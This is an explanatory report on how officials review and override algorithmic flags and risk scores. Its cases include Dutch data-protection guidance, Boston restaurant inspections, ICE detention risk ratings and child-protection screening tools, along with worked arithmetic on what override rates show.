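Staff at the Dutch benefits agency did not know why the software had flagged a case. A reviewer in that position cannot test the reason for the flag. She can only review the whole application or trust the score, and a long queue makes it tempting to trust the score.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives examples of mistakes that a person would catch quickly, such as a misplaced comma that makes an amount look enormous, or an address field that is empty because the applicant's address is protected. A reviewer who can see which field raised the score will often recognise such an error. If she sees only "0.5", she doesn't know where to look or whether 0.5 is high. Showing the score in red may suggest that the applicant has already committed fraud.

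Experiments give less support to explanations than these examples suggest. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants decided whether to grant or deny parole. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, and 56.6% when they also saw explanations of its fairness. A difference that small could easily be chance. The measure also counts agreement with both right and wrong recommendations, so even a large fall would not have shown that people were judging better.

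*Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests language models, but it also summarises earlier research on human users. In that research, explanations sometimes made people rely on the software too much, but they reduced over-reliance when checking the software's answer was easier than doing the task alone.

Anyone who designs an alert can use that condition. A reviewer who reads "Costs are 78% of sales, and most caterers report about half that" knows to look for an unusual purchase, and one receipt may settle the question. A chart of the weights that the model gave to forty features may explain the score more faithfully, but it gives her nothing to check. It may still impress her, and so make her more confident without making her more accurate.

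It is also unclear how far laboratory findings apply to officials. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited people on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, often for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent where experts worked on tasks from their own jobs.

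This is encouraging for tax inspectors, though it rests on a few studies. The survey's explanation is that online participants had no incentive to check the AI's advice. An inspector who has to close a set number of cases each day may also have little incentive to check it.

### Independent evidence and the order of judgement

A reviewer adds little by rereading the data the model used, so an agency can have the reviewer examine different information. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a delivery company that handles complaints about its drivers this way. An algorithm selects complaints by the customer's rating. An employee then judges whether each complaint is specific and serious, since a vague one may come from a customer who only wants to harass the driver.

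To get outside evidence, the reviewer may need to write to the caterer and ask about her costs. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that such a request can itself affect someone significantly, so it wants reviewers to learn when further questions are useful and what alternatives they have. For instance, the reviewer might find the van in a vehicle register without writing to anyone.

The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence may also matter. People tend to hold on to the first figure or label they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If a file is headed "potential fraudster", the reviewer may read the rest in that light. An agency can instead ask her to read the file and record a provisional view before she sees the software's score. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce over-reliance.

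One likely reason is that people are less willing to change an answer once they have committed to it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants solved reasoning puzzles, rated their confidence on a five-point scale and then saw the AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer.

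The analysis controlled for whether the participant and the AI were right, so the pattern does not simply reflect confident people knowing more. An official who judges first and is confidently mistaken may therefore be harder to correct. However, the researchers ran this analysis after the fact on a small group and call it exploratory.

Having reviewers judge a case before they know the algorithm's result is harder in enforcement than in a laboratory, because they know that every file in the alert queue has triggered an alert. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing in files on randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, as one Dutch public body already does.

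If the tax authority added one unflagged return for every five flags, the reviewers would have 1,150 more cases, which would take 1.6 more days at 5 minutes a case and almost 10 at 30 minutes. The software missed 200 violators among 94,250 unflagged returns, so the extra cases would contain only two or three violators. The benefit would be that reviewers could not assume every file is suspicious.

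A two-step review could also meet both the Dutch authority's demand that reviewers be informed and some agencies' wish to keep them impartial. The reviewer could first record a view based on the file alone. She would then see the score and the reason for it, and check whether the software's assumption holds. Her first view would stay on record, so she or a supervisor could see whether the score had changed her mind.

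### The competence to recognise a violation

A reviewer may fully understand the software and still be unable to tell whether anyone broke the law. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners who work against deceptive web design, six of them at European data protection or consumer agencies. Deceptive designs mislead or pressure users into choices that benefit the company. Examples are a cookie banner with no "reject" button and a countdown timer for an offer that never ends.

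These practitioners already use software to visit thousands of websites, take time-stamped screenshots, detect missing buttons and compare contract clauses with earlier court cases. They can tolerate errors at this stage because they use flags only to decide where to look. They insist that a person carry out the later step of establishing a violation.

Their main reason is that academic researchers train the tools on catalogues of deceptive designs, but an agency has to show that a particular screen violates a particular article of law. Some cases are simple, such as the missing "reject" button. Others depend on court rulings, which are "never as clear cut as we want", according to one consumer official.

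The reviewer may also need a decisive fact that the software cannot collect. A shop may lawfully tell customers that only two items are left if this is true, but a program that scans the web page cannot check the shop's stock. To find out, the agency has to ask the company for its records or carry out an audit. It may even need a certified document from the website registry to prove who owns the site.

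The practitioners also thought about judges, because a company that faces a fine can challenge every step of the investigation. Officials therefore want evidence they can trace and reproduce. Several practitioners distrusted language models for this reason, and one tool had wrongly reported that information was missing from a page.

Human experts overlook things too. When one consumer agency compared a language-model tool with its own staff on the same websites, the tool identified more possible deceptive designs, which an official there found "quite surprising". The staff rejected some of the tool's findings but thought many were worth pursuing. This is a reason to let software search and have people validate what it finds, at least for now.

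Rossi and Parkin recorded what practitioners believe about human judgement, but did not measure how often that judgement is right. People whose expertise is in question have an interest in defending it. The interviews date from January to April 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so the complaints about their reliability may be out of date. The point about the warehouse still holds, because a regulator cannot find out what a company has in stock from web pages, however well a model reads them.

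Expert review is also scarce. A consumer official told Rossi and Parkin that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". The same official worried that agencies might pursue some practices simply because tools to detect them are easier to build. Reviewers who see only what the tool can find cannot correct this bias.

It is less clear what agencies should teach their reviewers. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a review of human oversight of AI in public benefits, concluded that research does not yet show which forms of oversight suit that work or what training the overseers need. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes that reviewers know roughly how the algorithm reaches its results, how often it errs and some basic statistics. It also asks whether reviewers could decide the case without the algorithm. Where nobody knows both the law and the software,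 it suggests a team.

A reviewer who hears that the software "catches 80% of violations" may think that a flag is 80% likely to be right. In the tax example, six flags in seven are wrong. Reviewers should learn this in training before they open their first file, and teaching it would cost almost nothing.

### Time and authority to disagree

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens does not set a minimum time for review, because the right amount depends on the decision. As an example of too little time, it cites a study of content moderators at a large social network, who typically had a few seconds for each post an algorithm had flagged. The researchers suspected that the company employed the moderators partly to give the appearance of human control.

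Experiments have not settled whether hurried reviewers defer to the software more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes the earlier evidence on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. An agency therefore cannot assume that mistakes will fall in proportion to the time it adds. A stronger reason to give reviewers more time is that some evidence takes time to get. A reviewer can compare a wage with the employer's report in five minutes, but needs longer to ask the caterer about her costs and wait for an answer.

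How much effort it takes to disagree with an alert matters separately from how much time the reviewer has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections.

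Many agencies build this kind of obstacle into their procedures, often for good reasons. Suppose a reviewer can escalate a tax return with one click but must spend ten minutes writing a note to dismiss it. The ten reviewers in the example dismiss 4,040 flags, so the notes would take them more than 11 working days, while reviewing the entire queue at 5 minutes a case would take 8. Asking for a one-line reason for every decision would leave a record without making escalation easier than dismissal.

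Some obstacles are less visible, such as not knowing how to correct an alert. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens imagines a manager who receives an automated warning about an employee's performance and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person. She has the authority to reject the warning, but nobody has shown her how to change it in the system.

Fear had a similar effect in Polish employment offices, which used an algorithm to profile unemployed people. Advisers could correct its results but rarely did. According to their handbook, the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design the tool warned them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves".

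The Polish case complicates the argument that agencies should record overrides. Under SCHUFA, these records may be an agency's best evidence of meaningful review, but keeping them can discourage reviewers from overriding. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that monitoring can have this chilling effect, and thinks an agency can limit it through how it monitors and what it tells staff. It wants reviewers to be free to contradict the algorithm without being punished for honest mistakes, while the agency still checks the quality of their work. It leaves the agency to decide how to do both.

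*Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) includes further suggestions from organisations and academics who responded to the consultation. One wanted a written procedure for reviewers who doubt the algorithm. Others warned against blaming individual reviewers for errors that began with broader choices, and feared that a reviewer's presence could make a system look legitimate while leaving nobody answerable for it. The tax example supports their concerns, because a reviewer with a few minutes for each case and six wrong flags in seven will make mistakes, and she did not set the time limit or the threshold.

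### The Dutch guidance as a checklist

The Dutch authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Digital Policy Alert writes that the guidance "requires" and "mandates" various measures, but the authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes it more modestly as practical help for organisations.

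The consultation version says it is not a checklist, because not every question suits every process. An agency can still use it as one by turning the advice into questions the agency can answer. The table does this for the main items and gives the evidence for each.

| Item | What an agency can check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Can the reviewer see the data behind the flag, correct it and add facts the software lacks? | Strong in logic, since review adds nothing without new evidence; the Dutch benefits case illustrates the failure but not its size |
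| Explanation | Does the reviewer learn why the software flagged this case? | Mixed; explanations help most when the reason is easy to check |
| Neutral display | Does the screen avoid red scores and labels such as "potential fraudster"? | Some; the authority cites research in which people saw more risk when shown a risk score, but none on colours |
| Order of judgement | Does the reviewer record a view before she sees the score? | Fairly good from experiments on other tasks; untested in the enforcement cases described here |
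| Breaking routine | Do reviewers also get unflagged cases, or planted errors they should catch? | Plausible, but the authority gives no results |
| Competence | Could the reviewer decide without the software, and does she know how often it errs? | Practitioners' testimony for legal expertise; no proven method of training |
| Workload | How many minutes does each case get, and how many does it need? | The arithmetic is certain; experiments on time pressure disagree |
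| Authority | Can the reviewer dismiss a flag without extra work or fear of punishment? | A large experiment on effort, and the Polish case on fear |
| Monitoring | How often do reviewers reject flags, and are they right when they do? | The first number alone cannot tell careful reviewers from random ones |

The authority already uses the guidance to supervise the tax administration, which on 1 December 2025 submitted its plan for testing its selection tools. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, its assessment of that plan, was largely positive but questioned the plan's definition of meaningful human intervention, which relied heavily on whether a reviewer could tell if the software had selected a case correctly.

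The authority replied that how an agency organises the review is essential, and referred the tax administration to the authority's own guidance. By 31 December 2026, the tax administration aims to finish testing the tools that pose the greatest potential risk to citizens and small businesses. It will then start correcting any faults.

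## How often do officials override automated recommendations?

None of the rules compared earlier requires an agency to record how often its reviewers disagree with the software, so much of the evidence comes from researchers who obtained an agency's files or joined a trial. The rates they found vary widely. American immigration officers objected to 1.7% of one kind of risk rating, while restaurant inspectors in Boston left unvisited more than two-thirds of the restaurants an algorithm suggested. Some of this difference reflects how willing officials were to follow the software, but much of it arises because the researchers counted different things.

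### Boston's restaurant inspectors

In 2016 Boston's 20 to 30 health inspectors decided for themselves which restaurants in their part of the city to visit first. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues worked with the city to compare the inspectors' choices with those of two algorithms (*How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, 2019).

The trial ran from 1 February to 25 March 2016, in four periods of about two weeks. At the start of each period, the head inspector asked the inspectors to rank the restaurants in their area by which they thought they should inspect first. A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of violations in past inspections. A second algorithm also used data from the review site Yelp, such as ratings, price range and opening hours. It was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

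The city took about fifteen restaurants from the top of each of the three lists and shuffled them into one list, called a docket, for each inspector to work through. Managers said the city had used data to add restaurants likely to have violations, but they did not mention an algorithm. The inspectors had submitted their own rankings first, so the researchers knew which restaurants each would have chosen unaided.

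Boston gives minor violations, such as standing water, a weight of 1, critical violations, such as fruit flies, a weight of 2, and violations that can directly cause illness, such as poor refrigeration, a weight of 5. The table shows the results for restaurants in the top 20 of each list.

| Who ranked the restaurant | Share inspected | Average weighted violations where inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 61% | 8.19 |
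| Simple algorithm | 32% | 12.21 (4.02 more) |
| Richer algorithm | 31% | 12.70 (4.51 more) |

Inspectors found about 50% more weighted violations per visit when they followed the algorithms' suggestions, but they were only half as likely to follow those suggestions as to visit their own picks. The difference between the two algorithms was too small to distinguish from chance.

The inspectors left nearly 70% of the algorithmic picks unvisited, but not all of these were overrides, because they also left 39% of their own picks unvisited when they ran out of time. A later draft, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues' *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, uses a slightly different sample and gives enough detail to estimate how much of the shortfall was a choice. The inspectors visited 280 of the 674 restaurants that were in at least one top 20, or about 42%. If they had worked down the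 shuffled dockets in order, they would have reached about 42% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly and about 42% of those that only an algorithm had. They reached 58% of the first group and 28% of the second.

Inspectors did not visit 72% of the algorithms' own suggestions, but about 58% would have gone unvisited even if inspectors had had no preference. Their preference for their own picks accounts for the remaining 14 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the city carried unvisited restaurants over to later dockets and changed how it filled the dockets halfway through the trial.

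### Were the inspectors right to choose differently?

Glaeser and colleagues could count violations only at restaurants that inspectors visited. If inspectors used local knowledge to skip the cleaner restaurants among the algorithms' suggestions, those skips would be corrective overrides, and the algorithms would look better than they were. The researchers checked whether inspectors had mainly visited restaurants that the algorithms ranked highly, and found that any such tendency was small. This makes the problem less of a concern but doesn't rule it out, since an inspector might know that a restaurant is clean whatever its rank. The researchers also had incomplete rankings, with at least 93% of each algorithm's but only 72% of the inspectors', because some inspectors submitted short lists.

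Inspectors may also have had aims other than finding violations. When city staff asked them after the pilot why they had departed from the dockets, they most often cited distance. Glaeser and colleagues tested this explanation in the later draft and found that inspectors often went to a restaurant that was farther away than one the algorithm had suggested and they had not yet visited. The inspectors also did not do significantly better at reaching overdue, popular or seriously unsafe restaurants.

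The inspectors seem instead to have followed rules of thumb. The businesses they picked had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 years for the richer algorithm's picks and 3.2 years for the simpler one's. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants.

Concern about fairness is harder to rule out as a reason for overrides. Both algorithms were more likely than the inspectors to select restaurants serving what the researchers call ethnic cuisine, and some inspection departments are wary of this. A restaurant's recorded violations also depend on who inspected it. If two restaurants were equally dirty, the one with the stricter inspector would have the worse record, and the simple algorithm would keep sending inspectors back to that one.

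The journal version, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues' *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (2024), concludes that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to pursue other objectives, but that the overrides did not improve outcomes. The researchers also interviewed 55 inspection departments, all of which left inspectors considerable authority over whom to visit.

The earlier draft reports on 29 of these interviews in more detail. One manager pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches, which software might not account for. In one department that used algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors never looked at them, and only four consulted them every week. Boston experimented with targeting for a few more years, then returned to scheduling inspections by the number of visits each restaurant must have and by complaints.

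### American immigration officers

Boston's inspectors overrode the algorithms by not turning up, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains and deports migrants, records disagreement more formally. Since 2012 its officers have used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain or release people they have already arrested. These cases differ from tax or safety alerts because they begin after an arrest and the stakes for the person are higher, but the official's task is similar. The software rates the case, and a supervisor decides whether to follow its recommendation.

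The software gives points for a person's criminal record, immigration history and ties to the community. It uses the points to rate the risk that the person will flee and the risk to public safety, each as low, medium or high. The two ratings determine the recommendation, which was originally to release, detain, detain but allow release on bond (a payment the person forfeits if she does not appear), or let the supervisor decide. The Obama administration introduced the tool to reduce detention.

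An officer or supervisor who disagreed with the software's recommendation had to type in an explanation. For *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) obtained records of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016 through a freedom of information request and counted these objections, which they call dissent. They compared an early version of the software with one from 2015–16.

| Software version | Dissent from low security ratings | Dissent from high security ratings | Gap in percentage points |
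|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (2012–13) | 32.6% | 17.8% | 14.9 |
| 6.3 (2015–16) | 20.3% | 1.7% | 18.6 |

Officers objected to ratings less often under the later version, but their objections became far more one-sided. They were nearly twice as likely to object to a low rating as to a high one under the early version, and about twelve times as likely under the later one.

Final decisions also leaned towards detention. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) examined 124,543 cases from January 2014 to February 2015. The software's scoring rules implied release for more than 17% of these people, but ICE released only 8%. The law explains part of this gap, because it requires ICE to detain some groups whatever their scores. Counting every departure from the scores as an override would therefore include some detentions that officers did not choose.

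### Elections and the officers' union

Officers' rate of dissent also changed while the scoring rules stayed the same. Under the early version, it fell from 30% to just over 15% in the year after the 2012 election. Under the later version, it rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. Officers getting used to a new tool could explain the fall, but not the rise.

Koulish and Calvo think politics can affect how often officers override automated recommendations. ICE agents had sued the Obama administration in 2012 over policies they considered too lenient, and their union endorsed Donald Trump for president on 26 September 2016. In the 44 days around the endorsement, officers dissented from an average of 26% of low security ratings. The rate was 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that.

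The jump is striking, but it comes from only two days, and dissent also varied with the day of the week. In the paper's statistical model of the same period, average dissent from low ratings is 7.4%, not 26%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The jump is therefore better evidence that the endorsement had an effect than of the effect's size.

The officers might also have been responding to a change in the people they were arresting. To separate the two explanations, Koulish and Calvo used a method that economists developed to study wage gaps. It splits the gap in dissent between low and high ratings into two parts:

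gap = (difference between the cases × how officers respond to highly rated cases) + (the low-rated cases × difference in how officers respond)

One part of the gap would remain even if officers responded to the features of every case in the same way. The other part arises because officers treat similar features differently depending on the rating. The model included the person's flight risk, the office's recent caseload and how far away the election was. The second part made up 4.7 of the 14.9 percentage points under the early version and 9.9 of 18.6 under the later one. In both years, it was larger closer to the election.

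Koulish and Calvo call this second part "punitive bias", but their method cannot show that it is all bias, because it also contains anything the model left out. For example, an officer may have learned something worrying in an interview that was never recorded as data, which would be private information rather than bias. There is less reason to expect officers to gain more of this information in the weeks before an election, so the timing is the stronger evidence that politics mattered.

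### ICE changes the software to match its officers

In January 2014, ICE told its field offices that it was changing the scoring to match the decisions officers were already making. It wanted a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override" the recommendations. The maximum public safety score for a low rating fell from 4 points to 3, and the minimum for a high rating fell from 12 to 9. Two traffic offences in the past five years were now enough for a medium rating, which ruled out a recommendation of release.

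The changes of February 2015 were larger, and followed President Obama's announcement of new enforcement priorities. Entering the country without authorisation after January 2014 added 14 points to a person's flight risk score, and 9 points were enough for a high rating. The software also stopped recommending bond for anyone. Other changes lowered scores, as most traffic offences no longer counted towards the public safety score. But according to Koulish and Evans, ICE suspended the release recommendation in 2017, and by 2019 it was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk.

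In the journal version of their study, Koulish and Calvo (2021) report that larger gaps in dissent led to more punitive scoring in later versions. ICE used 19 versions between 2012 and 2016, but only two of the changes were substantial, and one of those was also prompted by the president's announcement. The 2014 memo is more convincing evidence than the statistical pattern because ICE states in it that the aim was to reduce overrides.

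ICE had partly rewritten the software to agree with its officers, so the falling dissent rate did not show that they had learned to trust it. Such changes can be justified, for example when reviewers keep dismissing the same kind of tax flag because the rule behind it is mistaken. But ICE does not appear to have based its changes on evidence that the officers' objections were right, such as evidence that the people they wanted to detain would otherwise have fled or committed crimes. Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first researchers to make the scoring method public, in *Manipulating Risk*, eight years after ICE began to use it.

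Plaintiffs in a lawsuit described by The Intercept (2020) argued that if ICE's New York office had been judging people individually by its own criteria, the share it released should have risen after 2017, because more of the people it arrested qualified for release.

The software also left many decisions entirely to supervisors. Dissent rates don't cover these decisions, because there was no recommendation to override. Koulish and Evans applied the scoring rules to 159,911 cases from February 2015 to October 2016. The rules implied detention without bond in 66,478 cases and release in 6,907. In the other 86,526, more than half, the software would have left the choice to a supervisor. ICE detained 146,374 people without bond. Even if they included everyone in the first two groups, at least 72,989 must have come from the third, or 84% of that group. Many of them may have been people whom the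 law required ICE to detain, in which case supervisors had no choice.

### Caseworkers who saw a score

Some software gives a score without recommending a decision. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child protection caseworkers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 on the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. A score below 9 meant a risk of less than 5%, and a score of 20 meant a risk of 35%.

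Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the risk score. These teams discussed each report and reached a view before they looked at the score and made their final decision. Experimental research supports this order as a protection against relying too much on software.

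The caseworkers showed little sign of over-relying on the score. If it matched their view, they said so and moved on. They paid attention to very high and very low scores, but scores in the middle frustrated them. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and said she did not know what it meant. For each score, the screen also showed the percentage of children whom the authorities later removed. This would have answered her question, but nobody discussed it.

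When a score contradicted the team's view, caseworkers usually looked for a flaw in the score. They said it gave too much weight to a family's history or to factors such as alcohol, and that it lacked context. In one case, they decided not to investigate despite a score of 19, because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them.

Some of these objections were sound, because the tool used 460 pieces of administrative data but nothing from the new report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured. Others were mistaken, because caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score when the tool did not use criminal records. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

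Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed a decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team switched from taking no action to having someone look into the concerns because one caseworker was uneasy. If this pattern holds generally, showing scores to people who have already decided may add a few investigations and prevent hardly any.

The researchers also found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate. This is surprising because, if the caseworkers and the tool had both assessed the same risk reasonably well, higher scores should have tended to coincide with decisions to investigate, even if the score never changed anyone's mind. Part of the explanation may be that the tool predicted removal from home over two years, while the caseworkers were deciding whether a particular report justified an investigation now.

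An override rate for Douglas County would depend on the threshold the researcher chose for a recommendation to investigate. Dropping a report with a score of 12 would be an override if the threshold were 10, but compliance if it were 15.

The study covers one county, which has since updated the tool. The tool was new at the time, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. They also worked in teams and spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. A tax reviewer working alone through a long queue may treat a score differently.

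### What the rates measure

The table sets the findings side by side. None of the three systems still works as it did when researchers studied it.

| Setting and year | What counted as an override | Rate | What became of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston restaurant inspections, 2016 | Not visiting a restaurant in an algorithm's top 20 | 68% for the simple algorithm and 69% for the richer one, against 39% for inspectors' own picks | The city dropped it after a few years |
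| US immigration detention, 2012–13 | An officer's recorded objection | 32.6% of low and 17.8% of high security ratings | ICE made the scoring stricter in 2014 |
| US immigration detention, 2015–16 | The same | 20.3% of low and 1.7% of high security ratings | In use in 2021, but without the bond and release recommendations |
| Douglas County child protection, before the pandemic | None defined; researchers looked for decisions that changed after the team saw the score | Two decisions changed | The county has updated the tool |

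The effort needed to disagree explains some of the differences in override rates. Boston inspectors overrode the algorithm by driving somewhere else, and the city asked for their reasons only after the pilot. ICE officers had to write an explanation to override a recommendation. The Polish employment advisers described earlier rarely made corrections and feared having to justify them. Overrides should therefore be less common where disagreeing takes work or feels risky, even if the alerts are no better.

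Override rates also depend on whether the software agrees with what officials already believe. ICE officers seldom objected to a high rating, which supported the detention many of them favoured. Boston's inspectors had their own ideas about which restaurants were dirty, and the algorithms often selected different restaurants.

The Boston figures also combine formal overrides with recommended inspections that nobody carried out, and an agency should distinguish the two. In a formal override, someone rejects the recommendation on a known date, often with a reason, and a supervisor can check whether the decision was right. If the restaurant just stays on the docket, there is no such decision to check, and the inspector may have disagreed with the algorithm, run out of time or never read the list. The effect on the public can be the same, since a dirty kitchen stays open in each case, but the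 remedies differ. More inspectors would help if the problem is time, but would do little if inspectors distrust the list.

Official statistics can make unfinished work look like compliance with automated recommendations. Suppose a tax authority sends its reviewers 1,000 flags, and they escalate 380, dismiss 20 and never open the other 600. The authority could accurately report that reviewers overrode 2% of all flags, or 5% of those they decided, even though they escalated only 38%. Boston's researchers avoided this mistake because they counted visits and could see from the inspectors' own picks how much work would have gone undone anyway.

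### Why a rate alone proves little

Even a carefully measured override rate can have opposite explanations. In the invented example below, four agencies each review 1,000 flags. Two have accurate software and two do not. In each pair, one agency's reviewers weigh the evidence carefully and the other's dismiss flags without regard to it.

| Agency | Wrong flags | Flags dismissed | Wrong flags dismissed | Right flags dismissed |
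|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good alerts, careful reviewers | 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Bad alerts, hardly any scrutiny | 700 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Bad alerts, careful reviewers | 700 | 700 | 650 | 50 |
| Good alerts, stubborn reviewers | 50 | 700 | 35 | 665 |

The override rate is 5% at both of the first two agencies and 70% at both of the last two. Yet reviewers at the second agency escalate 665 mistaken flags, and those at the fourth dismiss 665 real violations. A target for the override rate would not help, because reviewers could meet it by dismissing the right number of cases at random.

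The override rate is more informative if the agency also knows what share of its alerts are correct. If 700 of 1,000 flags are wrong and reviewers dismiss only 50, they must have escalated at least 650 wrong ones. If only 50 are wrong and reviewers dismiss 700, at least 650 of the dismissals must be mistakes. In general, reviewers must have made at least as many mistakes as the difference between the number of wrong flags and the number of dismissals.

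In the earlier tax example, 86% of the flags were wrong. Reviewers who dismissed only 3% of them would be escalating at least 83 wrong flags for every 100 they reviewed, which would be enough to show that their review was failing. But when the share of flags dismissed is close to the share that are wrong, comparing them is almost no help in judging the reviewers' accuracy. Reviewers who dismiss 700 of 1,000 flags when 700 are wrong may have made no mistakes, or they may have dismissed all 300 real violations and only 400 of the wrong flags.

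A single rate can also hide whether officials disagree more with high ratings or low ones. ICE officials seldom dissented from high ratings but did so much more often from low ones, so a combined rate would be moderate and describe neither pattern. The rate can also change over time, as it did when dissent more than tripled in the run-up to the 2016 election while the software stayed the same.

To measure the precision of its alerts, an agency has to find out which ones were correct, including those its reviewers dismissed. Boston's researchers could not do this because they did not know how clean the unvisited restaurants were.

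## Do reviewers override the right alerts?

Once an agency knows which of its alerts were correct, it can calculate two rates that are more useful than the overall override rate. The corrective override rate is the share of wrong alerts that reviewers override. The mistaken override rate is the share of correct alerts that they override. Reviewers with good judgement have a high corrective override rate and a low mistaken override rate.

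### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose that software flags 1,000 tax returns and 200 of the flags are wrong. Two offices each review all 1,000 flags and dismiss 100. Reviewers at office A dismiss 90 wrong flags and 10 right ones. Reviewers at office B choose at random, so they dismiss about 20 wrong flags and 80 right ones.

| | Corrective rate | Mistaken rate | Wrong flags escalated | Right flags dismissed | Total errors |
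|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 45% (90 of 200) | 1.25% (10 of 800) | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Office B | 10% (20 of 200) | 10% (80 of 800) | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Approve every flag | 0% | 0% | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Both offices override 10% of flags. Office A makes 80 fewer errors than it would by approving every flag, and office B makes 60 more.

Review reduces the number of errors only if it removes more of them than it adds:

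corrective rate × number of wrong flags > mistaken rate × number of right flags

With four right flags for every wrong one, overrides reduce the number of errors only if reviewers are more than four times as likely to override a wrong flag as a right one. Office A's reviewers are 36 times as likely, but even that may not be enough for an agency that worries mostly about missed violations. If missing a violation is ten times as bad as escalating an honest case, office A's 110 escalated honest cases and 10 missed violations give a weighted total of 210 (110 + 10 × 10), slightly worse than the 200 from approving every flag.

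The condition is much easier to meet when most flags are wrong. In the earlier tax example, 4,950 flags were wrong and 800 were right. Reviewers who dismissed 100 of those at random would remove about 86 wrong flags and 14 right ones, so errors would fall even though the reviewers had used no judgement. A fair test of judgement has to compare reviewers with a method that dismisses the same number of flags, such as a random draw or the software's own ranking.

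### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

Researchers seldom know which recommendations were wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let them find out. Workers on the county's child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home and how likely someone is to report the child again. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

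After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so a family with a history of child welfare cases could look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with those call workers saw. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. The researchers excluded reports that the county must investigate by law, such as those alleging sexual abuse, because call workers had no choice about them. This left 11,802 reports.

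Call workers were good at catching reports whose displayed scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% if the corrected score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. If the corrected removal score was 18 or more, they investigated about equally often whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

Call workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake, so their corrective override rate for the mistaken marks was 43%. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report a mistaken override rate for the correctly marked reports, but it must have been below 34%, the override rate for all marked reports. It was probably about 29%, since call workers investigated 71% of the reports that deserved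 the mark. If so, they were about one and a half times as likely to override a wrong mark as a right one. Below the highest scores, there was no comparably clear sign that they resisted inflated ones.

This limits what the study implies for enforcement, where reviewers mostly deal with flags that may be too high. An official working through a queue of flagged tax returns does not see the returns that the software scored too low, so she cannot catch them. People in other jobs may also err in the opposite direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in which human mistakes had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

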